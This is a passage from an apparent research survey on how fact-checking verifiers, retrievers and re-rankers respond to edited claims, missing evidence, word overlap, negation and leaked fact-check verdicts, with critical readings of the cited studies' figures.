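The models' scores fell more than people's on all four datasets. The difference is clearest on film reviews, where people's scores barely fell. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so harder questions may account for nearly half of the model's drop.

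Scoring both halves of a pair also shows what kind of mistake a verifier makes. Aarnes and Setty tested Qwen3-8B on 5,227 VitaminC pairs in which the two evidence sentences differ only in a number. Without extra training, it got both halves right in 84.3% of pairs. A version trained on their edited claims did so in 54.5%, although it had recognised 97.7% of the claims they falsified. The reported error rates imply that this version gave both evidence sentences the same verdict in nearly all the pairs it failed.

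The verifier accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that something "grossed more than $25 million", apparently because it had learned to check whether two numbers were close. This worked on the edited claims, where the false number was usually not close to the number in the evidence. A verifier can therefore pass a sensitivity test that edits claims but fail one that edits evidence.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can only reveal faults in a model. A model that scores well on one may still misclassify examples with other small edits.

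### Taking away the evidence a verdict needs

A verifier may also keep its verdict when the decisive fact is missing. Atanasova and colleagues tested this by deleting part of the evidence and checking whether the verdict changed to "not enough information". FEVER pairs the claim that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005 with evidence that he discovered it in 1935. Deleting "in 1935" leaves a fluent sentence that still shares Dempster's name with the claim but no longer refutes the date.

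The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on three datasets, FEVER, VitaminC and HoVer. HoVer's claims require evidence from several Wikipedia articles. A program removed either a whole sentence or an optional part of one, such as a date, an adjective or a subordinate clause. They used only items that all three models had got right with the full evidence. Three annotators then judged whether each item's remaining text was enough for a verdict, without using outside knowledge. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.81.

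The resulting dataset, SufficientFacts, has 1,000 items for each of three outcomes. Annotators judged the evidence insufficient in 972 of the items where the models all predicted that it was insufficient, 430 of those where the models all predicted that it was still sufficient, and 823 of those where the models' predictions differed.

The 430 cases show that three models can all reach the same verdict from evidence that doesn't establish it. The models don't necessarily miss 43% of all gaps, though, because the researchers chose equal numbers of items for each outcome. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models relied on patterns in the claims or on stored knowledge. Word overlap is another possible explanation, since deleting a date from the evidence leaves most of the words it shares with the claim.

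Missing sentences were harder to detect than missing phrases. When all three models classified the evidence as sufficient after a sentence was removed, they were wrong in 156 of 200 HoVer cases and 119 of 200 FEVER cases. For missing phrases, the figures were 55 for HoVer, 51 for FEVER and 49 for VitaminC. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that VitaminC's contrasting pairs taught models which parts of the evidence matter, but its figure was only two lower than FEVER's.

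The models detected the gap in 63% of cases when the evidence lacked a date, but in only 21% when it lacked an adverb. Some of those adverbs matter less than a date. For example, one claim says that a man "heavily revised" a screenplay, and it might be reasonable to accept evidence that says only that he revised it.

### Language models and edited claims

In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) ran invariance tests on language models. They edited 9,999 FEVER test claims in 16 ways, left the evidence unchanged, and expected the same verdicts. The edits included contractions, synonyms, typing errors and "leet" spelling, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols ("M3xican"). They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with various prompts, and a BERT model trained on FEVER. The table shows accuracy in per cent, using one prompt per language model. The prompts for Llama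 and Gemma had no worked examples, and the one for Mistral had six.

| Edit to the claim | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 77.4 | 83.8 | 94.0 |
| Contractions | 47.6 | 75.7 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| Numbers written as words | 47.2 | 74.7 | 81.8 | 81.6 |
| Synonyms for adjectives | 46.8 | 74.3 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| Swapped letters | 39.1 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 71.9 |
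| Shuffled words | 35.7 | 65.0 | 59.9 | 73.2 |
| Leet spelling, higher setting | 37.5 | 50.9 | 43.0 | 48.7 |

Leet spelling caused the largest drops for every model except Llama with this prompt. BERT lost 45 points and Mistral 41. Asking the models to think step by step didn't solve the problem, since Mistral still fell from 81.1% to 42.7%. With worked examples, Llama also fell from 66.6% to 41.2% when the researchers added "and true is true" three times to the end of each claim.

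BERT scored between 81.4% and 81.6% on the contraction, number-word and synonym edits, and Llama between 46.8% and 47.6%, even though these edits have little in common and many claims contain no contraction or number to change. Part of these smaller drops may therefore come from some shared difference in how the researchers prepared the original and edited claims. It is safer to compare the edits with one another than with the unedited claims.

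Leet spelling also has little to do with shortcuts. It breaks familiar words into unfamiliar pieces, so a model may no longer recognise what the claim is about. Mamta and Cocarascu found that models often responded to visually altered letters by changing a correct verdict to "not enough information". This is a weakness in a fact-checker for social media, but it differs from accepting a false claim because its words look familiar. Replacing words with synonyms tests reliance on wording more directly, and it lowered Gemma's and Mistral's scores by only about three points.

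Aarnes and Setty's 2026 study follows up this work with tests on numbers, including the sensitivity tests that FactEval lacks. It extends their *NumPert* (2025), which found that leading models' performance dropped sharply when numbers changed. The new study tests two newer commercial models, although neither is now its maker's latest. The models must answer "true" or "false" to fact-checked claims, given evidence that already contains the answer. All the claims in the table below were true before editing.

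| Model | Unedited claims | Claims still true after editing | Claims false after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78.1 | 80.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 86.4 | 84.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on unedited claims | 95.8 | 95.8 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on edited claims too | 93.2 | 91.4 | 97.7 |

The version trained on unedited claims would look like the best model if the models were tested only on ordinary claims or only for invariance. Aarnes and Setty conclude that it learned to confirm a claim's surface form. The wording of the evidence may also have helped, because each falsified claim kept the original true claim's evidence.

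GPT-5.4 Pro's average of 74.0% understates how well it detects changed numbers, because it includes claims in which "#" symbols hide the number. The researchers count these claims as false, but GPT-5.4 Pro called only 17.0% of them false. A claim that the unemployment rate was "####" is not really false, and a three-way verifier could reasonably answer "not enough information". Without these claims, the model's average would be roughly 87%. It scored between 86% and 93% on every other type of change except reversed signs, where it scored 39.2% on only 52 claims.

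However, GPT-5.4 Pro also rejected about a fifth of the true claims. A model that tends to answer "false" will do well on claims edited to be false, whether or not it compares the numbers. Neither study controls for this by also editing false claims to make them true.

### When the edits are the problem

A model may fail on edited text because the wording is unnatural. Researchers can check for this by having people answer both versions, as Gardner and colleagues did, or by using edits that people made for other reasons, as VitaminC does.

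A third check compares an edit that keeps a number's value with a similar edit that changes it. Aarnes and Setty rewrote "3.5%" both as "three point five percent" and as "thirty-five percent". The two look equally unusual in a claim, so if a verifier treats them differently, the value is a more likely reason than the style. This comparison doesn't work for every type of edit. For example, Aarnes and Setty also changed "over 30 million filed" to "over 25–35 million filed", which is hard to interpret.

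An edit meant to preserve meaning can change it. In one of FactEval's examples, swapping letters in the claim "1997 was the year No Way Out was released" also turned 1997 into 1979, but the label remained "supported". Llama and Gemma answered "refuted", and the test counted both as wrong, although 1979 contradicts a release in 1997. Shuffling words can also change the meaning, since "Fiji is larger than Malta" and "Malta is larger than Fiji" contain the same words. A high flip rate on such items may mean that the model is detecting changes in meaning.

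The remedy is to have people label the edited items from the claim and evidence, without telling them the edit's purpose, and to drop items where their labels differ from the intended one. Sensitivity tests need the same check. In Schuster and colleagues' illustration of Fever-Symmetric, a new claim is that Stanley Williams moved from Cuba to California when he was 15. The evidence meant to support it says only that he belonged to a street gang with roots in Los Angeles, which establishes neither the move nor his age. The 94% agreement suggests that such cases are rare in Fever-Symmetric.

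Edits can also introduce new shortcuts. A model trained on Aarnes and Setty's full set of edits labelled every claim masked with "####" as false, but a model trained without masked claims labelled only 13.4% of them as false. The first model had learned that "####" means "false", which is as much a shortcut as treating "did not" as a sign of a refuted claim.

Training on contrasting pairs can produce high scores on a test that uses the same types of edit. The test should also include a type of edit absent from the training data, and a claim-only baseline should score no better than chance on the edited items. Fever-Symmetric meets the second condition by design.

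Aarnes and Setty also argued that a model that merely detected signs of editing would improve most on conspicuous changes. Their model gained 7.5 points when the new number was within 10% of the old one, but only 2.9 when it was more than 100% away. This is weak evidence that the model wasn't detecting edits, because it may have started with less room to improve on the obvious changes. VitaminC was a tougher test because its claims contain no machine-made edits, and the same model did worse on it after training than before.

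## When retrievers and re-rankers prefer matching words to evidence

Most paired tests give the verifier its evidence, but a working fact-checker has to find that evidence first. Its retriever can determine the verdict because the verifier sees only the top-ranked passages. If the verifier receives eight passages and the only one that refutes the claim ranks ninth, the best answer it can give is "not enough information". A weak verifier may instead mistake one of the eight for support.

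Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate this problem with the invented claim "The founder of Acme was born in France". Checking it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The third shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a search that favors shared words is unlikely to rank it above thousands of other passages about France.

They also measured how much accuracy depends on the search. In their small collections of annotated evidence, one search that combined keyword and dense retrieval found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the same verifier checked the same claims against the full sources. Part of the drop on AVeriTeC may have occurred because the evidence there changed from annotators' answers to web page text, which is harder to read as well as harder to find.

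Different passages don't always lead to a different verdict, though. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied a system that asks a language model to write an imaginary fact-checking article about a claim and then searches with that text. They ran it three times on 500 AVeriTeC claims, telling the model to support the claim, refute it, or give both sides. They then divided the number of documents shared by two searches by the number of distinct documents across both. The ratio was 0.42 for the supporting and refuting searches and 0.56 for the refuting and balanced ones.

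Bakke and Heggelund conclude that about half of the evidence was unique to each version. That is a little high, because two equally long lists with a score of 0.42 share about 59% of their documents. The verdicts still stayed largely stable. Several web pages may have reported the same facts, or the verifier may have depended little on the evidence. A strong bias toward "refuted" would also keep verdicts stable, and the standard version of the system labeled 334 of the 500 claims "refuted" and only 12 "not enough information".

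### When the evidence uses another name

Dense retrieval is supposed to find relevant passages whatever words they use. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Wikipedia articles in which annotators had already marked individual facts, such as that Albert Einstein studied at the University of Zurich. A template turned each fact into a question, such as "Where was Albert Einstein educated?" Each of the six tests used 250 questions, each answered by only one sentence in the article. The researchers could therefore build two versions of a document that differed in one respect and see which a retriever scored higher.

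They summarised the 250 score differences with a paired t-test:

t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √250)

A t above 1.97 means that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, at the usual 5% level.

In the name-variant test, the question used the shortest name on record for a person, place or work, and the document used either the same name or the longest one. For "When was Seyhun born?", one document began with "Seyhun" and the other with "Houshang Seyhoun", and both gave the date of birth. Documents with the exact match scored higher, with t = 14.37 for the retriever Contriever MSMARCO and 16.62 for Dragon+.

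These values show that the effect is real, but t values also grow with the number of pairs. Dividing them by √250 (about 15.8) gives average differences of 0.91 and 1.05 standard deviations. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, the document with the exact name would score higher in about 82% of pairs for Contriever MSMARCO and 85% for Dragon+.

When the question used the long name, both retrievers preferred the document with the long name (t was about 21 for each), so the match itself matters and the earlier result isn't just a general preference for short names. Fayyaz and colleagues used the short names for their main comparison because a long name has more words that can match.

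The test compares scores, so it doesn't show how often a different name pushes the evidence out of the top results. Literal matching is a real problem for these retrievers, but it was not the most common one. When the researchers examined 60 retrieval errors by hand, they linked 33 to long documents, 19 to a missing answer and 11 to literal matching, with some errors linked to more than one cause.

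In the other tests, retrievers gave the same evidence sentence a higher score when it came first in the document, when it stood alone, and when surrounding sentences repeated the name in the question. Fayyaz and colleagues also replaced the evidence sentence with one that named the same subject but left out the answer. The two Dragon models were the best at scoring the document with the answer higher. The original Contriever, which was not trained on labelled search results, gave the higher score to the document without it.

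### What the combined test cannot show

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined several of these preferences in one test. For the question "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", one document repeats the game's title twice and says the game received mixed reviews, but doesn't name the publisher. The other document names the publisher in a sentence placed between two copies of the same four unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria.

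Each of the eight retrievers chose the document with the answer in fewer than 10% of cases. Contriever and RetroMAE did so for 0.4% of the questions. ReasonIR-8B, a newer retriever trained for questions that require reasoning, did best at 8.0%. ColBERT, which stores a vector for every word piece instead of one for the whole text, reached 7.6%.

These figures are alarming, but they provide little evidence about word matching because the test changes several things at once. The document without the answer is shorter, repeats the name, and puts it first, while the one with the answer is mostly about something else. The test can't show how much each difference contributes. In the example, both documents contain the game's exact title, so a preference for exact names over variants can't explain the choice.

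The padding is also unusual, because irrelevant sentences in real passages normally concern the same subject as the rest of the passage. A retriever that has to represent a whole text with one vector could reasonably place this document closer to questions about Nigeria.

There is no keyword baseline either, and BM25 would probably fail too, so the result doesn't support going back to keyword search. Suppose the short document is a quarter of the average length and mentions the title three times, while the padded one is of average length and mentions it once. Each word of the title then adds about 1.9 times as much to the short document's score.

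The test also forces a choice between two documents, whereas a fact-checker passes several to the verifier, so a misleading passage ranked first does limited harm if the evidence is ranked second. The harm is clear when the model receives only the misleading passage. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the padded evidence document, so the padding had little effect. When given only the document that lacked the answer, it did slightly worse than with no document, partly because it sometimes replied that the document didn't contain the information.

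### Re-rankers on fact-checked claims

A re-ranker reads the claim and a passage together, so it should correct a retriever's preference for matching words. Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested six re-rankers on three datasets in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*. One dataset, DRUID, pairs 875 fact-checked claims with two to five web passages each. A passage counts as useful if it contains enough information to support or refute the claim.

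One claim in DRUID is that WikiLeaks has published the first list of black money holders in Swiss banks. A useful passage says that WikiLeaks never published such a list. Another passage, which consists of little more than "See attached file: List of Black Money Holders from Wiki", repeats much of the claim's wording but provides no evidence for or against it.

To find the claims where wording is most misleading, Hagström and colleagues defined a separation metric:

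D = highest similarity of any useful passage − highest similarity of any other passage

Similarity here is a passage's BM25 score with the claim, although the metric works with other measures. In the Fiji example, the Greenland sentence scored 2.7, and the passage about Viti Levu, which refuted the claim without sharing a content word, scored zero. With only these two passages, D would be −2.7. A negative D means that BM25 ranks a useless passage first. Adding the sentence about Kauai, which scored 5.5, would raise D to 2.8.

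The table shows how often, in per cent, each method ranked a useful passage first on DRUID. The query was just the claim in every column except the last. That column comes from a separate run in which the query named the person who made the claim and asked whether the claim was accurate.

| Method | All claims | D below −0.5 | D of −0.5 or more | All claims, changed query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 66 | 0 | 83 | 68 |
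| Jina base | 65 | 18 | 77 | 72 |
| Cohere | 68 | 10 | 83 | 69 |
| Jina turbo | 69 | 13 | 83 | 72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 72 | 34 | 82 | 79 |
| BGE | 73 | 24 | 85 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 32 | 83 | 83 |

When the claim was the query, the best re-rankers beat BM25 by only seven points. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, GPT-4o beat BM25 by 39 points (85% to 46%).

BM25's score of zero follows from how the researchers chose those claims, which make up 20% of the set, so the re-rankers' scores on the same claims are more informative. Even if only one of five passages is useful, a random choice would put it first 20% of the time. Cohere and both Jina models did worse than that, so something about the useless passages made them rank those passages higher. Shared words are the obvious explanation, but D can't separate it from two others: the useless passages are probably also close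 to the claim in topic, and the useful ones sometimes make little sense without the rest of the page.

GPT-4o did exactly as well as BM25 on the other 80% of claims, so its whole advantage came from the claims on which BM25 could not succeed.

DRUID is also a hard test for re-rankers because its builders used Cohere's re-ranker to select the passages. This removed many of the poor passages that a re-ranker can easily reject, and probably narrowed the gap between re-rankers and BM25. Changing the query from the claim alone to a question about whether the claim is accurate, with the claimant's name added, raised GPT-4o's score from 73% to 83%. Given only a claim, a language model may select passages that restate it, while the question makes clear that passages denying the claim are relevant too. It isn't certain whether the question or the name helped.

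### Passages that name the expected answer

A retriever can also favour a word that doesn't appear in the query. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested whether dense retrievers prefer passages that name an answer they already expect. One of their queries asks for the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy, an Indian politician. They compared three passages:

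- "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India."
- "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria."
- "Mukul Roy died in India."

The first two passages share the same words with the query, so BM25 would score them equally. A retriever that scores the first higher must be responding to the country. Avigad and colleagues measured how strongly each retriever's underlying language model favored "India" over "Bulgaria" when completing a sentence about Roy's citizenship. They then checked whether a stronger preference went with a larger gap between the two passages' scores.

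The correlation was positive for all eight retrievers, ranging from 0.21 to 0.52. DPR, an early dense retriever, ranked the passage with the expected answer higher in 62.5% of cases, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so in 94.6%. A retriever without this preference would do so about half the time.

Comparing the second and third passages is a harder test. Only the second is about citizenship, so a retriever that followed the question would always choose it. Qwen3-Embedding-8B preferred the third passage, about Roy's death in India, 65.0% of the time, and DPR preferred it 36.6% of the time. The results depended heavily on the type of fact, and some of the substitute sentences come close to answering the question.

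These rates probably overstate how often this happens in practice, because Avigad and colleagues included only facts for which the model already favoured the usual answer, and every passage was a single templated sentence. But they found a similar preference with natural passages and questions that have several correct answers, where evidence for the answer the model had learned tended to rank above evidence for the others.

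Word matching and the bias towards expected answers can favour different passages in a fact-checker. If the claim is that Roy is a Bulgarian citizen, word matching favours passages that mention Bulgaria, while the bias would favour passages that mention India. The bias might help here, because passages that mention India are likely to refute the claim. It does harm when the facts have changed. For example, a retriever whose language model learned that Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon could favour older pages consistent with that. Avigad and colleagues used questions in their tests, so their results apply most directly to systems that turn a claim into questions before searching.

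### Whether refuting evidence is harder to find

*MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for expert-level retrieval, points out that most retrieval datasets emphasise passages that support the query. A retriever developed on such data might miss passages that contradict a claim. The closest tests of this concern negation.

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) contains 2,556 pairs of paragraphs that differ mainly in a negation. In one pair, stainless steel replaced nickel in coins "except in" the United States and Canada in one paragraph, and "throughout" both countries in the other. For each paragraph, people wrote a question that only that paragraph could answer. A model gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right paragraph first for both questions, so random ranking would score 25%.

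None of the dense retrievers in that study scored above 12%, which is below chance. A retriever that ignores the difference between the two paragraphs ranks the same one first both times and scores zero, so a score below chance doesn't mean that the retriever reversed the meaning of negation. Keyword search scored 2%, but it was bound to do poorly because question writers could not use any word that appeared in only one of the two paragraphs.

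Newer models do better. Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Reproducing NevIR*. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 22.6%, and GritLM-7B, the best dense retriever, scored 39.0%. Language models that read both paragraphs and ranked them did much better: GPT-4o scored 70.1%, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 77.3%.

Dense retrievers that do poorly on NevIR may still be suited to fact-checking. In NevIR, retrieving a paragraph with the opposite meaning is an error, but in fact-checking that paragraph may be the refutation. A retriever that ignores "not" will give similar scores to "Fiji joined the United Nations in 1970" and "Fiji did not join the United Nations in 1970", so it should find a direct denial about as easily as a confirmation. The verifier has to interpret the negation correctly, but the first search may not need to. A re-ranker that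 handles negation well could even do harm if it treats the claim as a description of what to find and ranks denials lower.

A larger test fits this reading. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, used a language model to rewrite one statement in a document so that the document supported the opposite. In one example, a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" in the original and "often remains elevated" in the edited version. They made 63,372 such pairs and compared the two versions' scores for the same search topic.

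BM25 scored the original higher in about 84% of the pairs with the smallest edits and 69% of all pairs. Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so in 56% of all pairs, and a recent model from Jina in 52%. The paper treats this as a strength of BM25 because it tells the two versions apart better. But BM25 can't detect contradictions, so its preference presumably comes from edits that removed query words or made the document longer. A retriever that scores the two versions almost equally is better for a fact-checker that needs evidence from both sides.

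The edits were imperfect. Two people checked 120 pairs. One found that the edited document still supported the original statement in 42% of cases, and the other found this in 12%. If many edited documents still made the original point, similar scores would be less surprising. The documents also come from general search collections, not from fact-checking.

Some researchers treat finding contradictions as a separate task. *SparseCL* (2024) argues that ordinary similarity search does this poorly and proposes a score that combines similarity with a measure designed to detect contradictions. On two question-answering collections with contradictions written by GPT-4, the combined score improved accuracy by more than 30%. This is useful to someone who wants only contradictions, such as an editor cleaning a database. A fact-checker also needs passages that agree with the claim, so an ordinary search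 that returns both may work better.

Refuting evidence may be harder to find for a simpler reason. Many refutations never explicitly deny the claim. "Viti Levu is the largest island in Fiji" refutes "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" without containing "not" or "Kauai". In FEVER, evidence shares fewer words with refuted claims than with supported ones, which should make refuting evidence harder to find by keyword search. None of these negation tests covers such refutations, because their pairs keep most of the wording the same. A direct test would take true and false claims from the same collection and compare how often the evidence for each reaches the verifier.

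Searching with more than one text is a plausible precaution. Bakke and Heggelund retrieved noticeably different documents with supporting and refuting articles, so merging the two lists would widen the evidence, but they don't report whether the refuting article found more refutations. The method can also bias the search, because their model sometimes refused to write a supporting article for a claim it judged false.

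### When shared words are the right guide

Most claims that need checking contain a name, a date or a number, and a passage that lacks all of them is usually irrelevant. On DRUID, BM25 put a useful passage first for two thirds of the claims, slightly ahead of one of the re-rankers. It also scored all the passages from Natural Questions in half a minute on a laptop, while GPT-4o took more than two hours through an online service.

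Training a retriever to rely less on matching words can make it worse at ordinary searches. When van den Elsen and colleagues trained a dense retriever on NevIR's pairs, its score on that test rose from 11.1% to 50.1%, but it began to return passages about other famous people instead of the person in the query. They measured performance on ordinary searches by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage. The version with the best NevIR score reached 0.06. Much of the damage was avoidable, since stopping the training at a point that balanced the two tests gave 0.20 and still 48.9% on NevIR.

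DRUID may make keyword search look better than it is, however. Both useful passages for the WikiLeaks claim come from fact-checking websites, and articles that debunk a claim repeat it, which makes them easy to find by their wording. For a claim that nobody has checked yet, the evidence is more likely to be a report or a table whose author had never heard of the claim. BM25 did badly on this kind of evidence in Usmanova and colleagues' tests with scientific abstracts.

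It is unclear how much the newest embedding models change this. Avigad and colleagues and Abrishamchian and colleagues both published in 2026, but the strongest retriever in the first study and one of the two dense retrievers in the second come from the 2025 Qwen3-Embedding family. Neither study compares keyword and dense search on a fact-checking collection, so the case for combining them still rests mainly on each finding passages that the other misses.

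## How the wording and presentation of evidence affect the verifier

The wording of a passage can still influence the verdict after retrieval. For example, one web page might report a fact neutrally and cite a study, while another reports the same fact in words that closely match the claim. A verifier that relies on what the pages establish should not give the second page more weight. Researchers test for such biases by editing, moving or deleting evidence and checking whether the verdict changes.

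### Relevance and signs of reliability

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) compared the effect of relevance with that of features that make people trust a text. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, then searched Google for pages on both sides and kept the most relevant passage from each page. The set they used for Llama 2 Chat had 238 questions and 2,208 passages averaging 365 words each.

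A model received one passage arguing for "yes" and one arguing for "no", and had to answer using only those texts. Wan and colleagues measured how convincing each passage was by its win rate:

win rate = comparisons in which the model gave the passage's answer / all its comparisons with opposing passages

They paired each passage with at least five opposing passages and tested each pair in both orders. A passage with five opponents therefore has ten comparisons, and if the model's answer agrees with it in seven, its win rate is 70%.

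In tests of five models from 2023, a passage's readability and variety of vocabulary did not correlate with its win rate for any model. Its similarity to the question, measured with a dense retriever, correlated strongly with win rate for every model except GPT-4. That exception may mean little, because the GPT-4 analysis used only 38 samples, compared with 242 to 334 for the others.

To test for cause and effect, Wan and colleagues had a language model edit the passages that argued for "yes". Some edits added scientific references or made the text more confident, technical or objective. Others made it more relevant, for example by adding keywords or an opening line stating the question it addressed. Compared with a control edit that added "Thanks for reading!", the relevance edits raised win rates substantially. The other edits had no effect or lowered them.

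The opening line that repeats the question is the best evidence that presentation matters, because it adds no facts and takes neither side. But the researchers edited only the "yes" passages, so repeating the question might have made the models more likely to answer "yes" without making the passage more convincing. Another relevance edit added a sentence that stated the answer directly, such as that producing a bottle of water uses more water than the bottle holds. That edit changes the evidence itself, so a model could reasonably change its answer.

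The edits for style have a similar problem. In one example, the original text calls a desk phone "probably more secure than a cell phone", while the objective version says only that landlines "may offer more secure communication". The rewritten passage makes a weaker case, so it should win less often. The model also isn't clearly wrong to ignore added references, since anyone can add a reference and the model had no way to check it.

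Two later studies examined trust in sources more directly. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models change their beliefs more when a claim comes from a reliable source, and found almost no difference. The prompt presented the claim only as something a source had said, so the models might have been sensibly discounting hearsay. To check this, the researchers told two models that someone had verified the claim or that a system had retrieved it, using 2,000 cases per model. The source's reliability still had no significant link to the size of the change in belief.

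The phrasing of the attribution affects models. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) replaced "learned" with "someone said" and kept the information the same, and models changed their probabilities less. This is reasonable, since hearsay is weaker evidence. But the models also moved in the wrong direction more often, which is harder to justify.

### Evidence from real searches

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied the same question with passages from real searches. They built DRUID, the dataset later used to test re-rankers. It matches 1,329 claims with web passages to make 5,490 pairs, and two annotators judged each pair. Half of the retrieved passages had no clear stance on the claim or too little information to settle it.

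Their measure, ACU, compares the probabilities that a model gives to "true", "false" and "none" before and after it reads a passage. If p0 is the probability of an answer without the passage and p1 is its probability with the passage, then:

- change = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0) if the probability rises
- change = (p1 − p0) / p0 if it falls

ACU is the average of the three changes, with the sign reversed for answers that the passage should make less likely. It ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose a refuting passage raises the probability of "false" from 0.3 to 0.7 and lowers "true" from 0.5 to 0.2 and "none" from 0.2 to 0.1. The changes are 0.57, −0.60 and −0.50, so ACU is (0.57 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 3, or about 0.56. A negative score means that the passage moved the model away from the answer the passage supports.

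The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B on DRUID and on two artificial datasets, CounterFact and ConflictQA. Refuting passages often produced negative scores on the artificial datasets but rarely did on DRUID, where supporting passages also had less influence. The artificial datasets are unusual partly because they are designed to contradict what models have learned. Supporting passages conflicted with Llama's own answer in 97% of cases in CounterFact and 58% in DRUID.

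No single feature of DRUID's passages correlated strongly with ACU. Word overlap between claim and passage was the best predictor of ACU for supporting passages in ConflictQA, but it predicted little in DRUID. References to outside sources made little difference, as Wan and colleagues had also found.

The weak correlation with overlap is compatible with the effect of Wan and colleagues' opening line, because they changed one feature at a time, while DRUID's passages differ in many ways. The re-ranker that selected DRUID's passages had also probably removed most candidates with little similarity to the claim. Overlap may still influence a verifier, but it explains little of why the verifier follows one retrieved passage and not another.

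The type of source mattered more. Both models followed refuting passages more closely when the passages came from fact-checking sites. Hagström and colleagues suggest that such articles address the claim directly and use assertive language. They may also state the verdict.

### Passages that state the verdict

In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) call evidence "leaked" if it contains information that existed only after someone had checked the claim. For example, their study includes the claim that Google Earth found an SOS from a woman stranded on a desert island. The search results include the words "The Truth: The story is a hoax", so a verifier can label the claim correctly by recognising the word "hoax".

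MultiFC is a collection of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations, with Google results as evidence. A search for known web addresses and telltale phrases found leaked evidence for 69.7% of 16,244 false or misleading claims in the collection. In a manual check, 97 of 100 flagged claims did have leaked evidence, as did 32 of 100 claims that the search had not flagged. These rates suggest that the true share is about 77%.

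Excluding fact-checking sites doesn't solve the problem, because other sites repeat their verdicts. One leaked snippet came from Pinterest.

Hansen and colleagues had shown that models could predict verdicts in this data from search results without seeing the claim. Glockner and colleagues tested whether leaks explained this by training BERT on the same data and dividing the test claims by whether their search had found a leak. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

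| Input to BERT | PolitiFact, leak / no leak | Snopes, leak / no leak |
|---|---|---|
| Titles of search results | 54.6 / 21.6 | 64.6 / 51.5 |
| Text of search results | 37.2 / 24.5 | 66.3 / 55.0 |
| Titles and text | 59.2 / 23.0 | 67.6 / 53.7 |
| Claim, titles and text | 59.3 / 25.9 | 68.7 / 57.2 |

On PolitiFact, whenever the input included titles, accuracy was more than twice as high for claims with leaks as for those without. For the claims with leaks, titles were more useful than text, probably because a headline often contains the verdict. Adding the claim to the titles and text improved accuracy by only 0.1 points. The Snopes figures are harder to interpret because a model can do well by always answering "false", especially on the claims with leaks. But Glockner and colleagues also tested the same claims with leaked and unleaked evidence, and report that the leaks made a difference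 on both sites.

When a claim has already been checked, a verifier can reasonably reject it because a reliable fact-check calls it a hoax. That article may be the best evidence available. But the verifier's score on such claims is weak evidence of how it will handle claims that haven't been checked yet.

Without leaked evidence, a search may find nothing that refutes a false claim. Among the 100 claims that the search had not flagged, only 15 had unleaked evidence against them. Glockner and colleagues also studied how professional fact-checkers had refuted 75 false claims. In 49 cases, the fact-checkers had to establish where the claim came from. For instance, they refuted the claim that half a million sharks would die to make COVID-19 vaccines by showing that it rested on a false assumption about the vaccines' ingredients. No page reports that the sharks will not die. A verifier that is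 given only ordinary search results might therefore be right to answer "not enough information".

### Removing the verdict and altering the rest

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, removed such statements before testing verifiers. The claims came from EuroVerdict, a collection of fact-checked European claims, with 190 each in English, German, Greek and Romanian. GPT-4o mini deleted every sentence in the fact-checking articles that stated or strongly implied a verdict. Shah then damaged the remaining text in four ways:

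- Deleting random sentences.
- Deleting the sentences most similar to the claim.
- Altering details in the sentences most similar to the claim.
- Replacing sentences with random ones in the same language.

Each kind of damage affected either 40% or 70% of the relevant sentences. The verifiers were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which could answer "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

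Altering details reduced accuracy the most. Llama's accuracy on the English claims fell from 80.0% to 22.1% at the 40% level and 16.8% at the 70% level. Deleting the most similar sentences at the 40% level reduced it only to 55.8%. On the German claims, accuracy at the 40% level fell from 70.5% to 30.5% with altered details, 49.5% with random deletions and 66.8% with random replacements.

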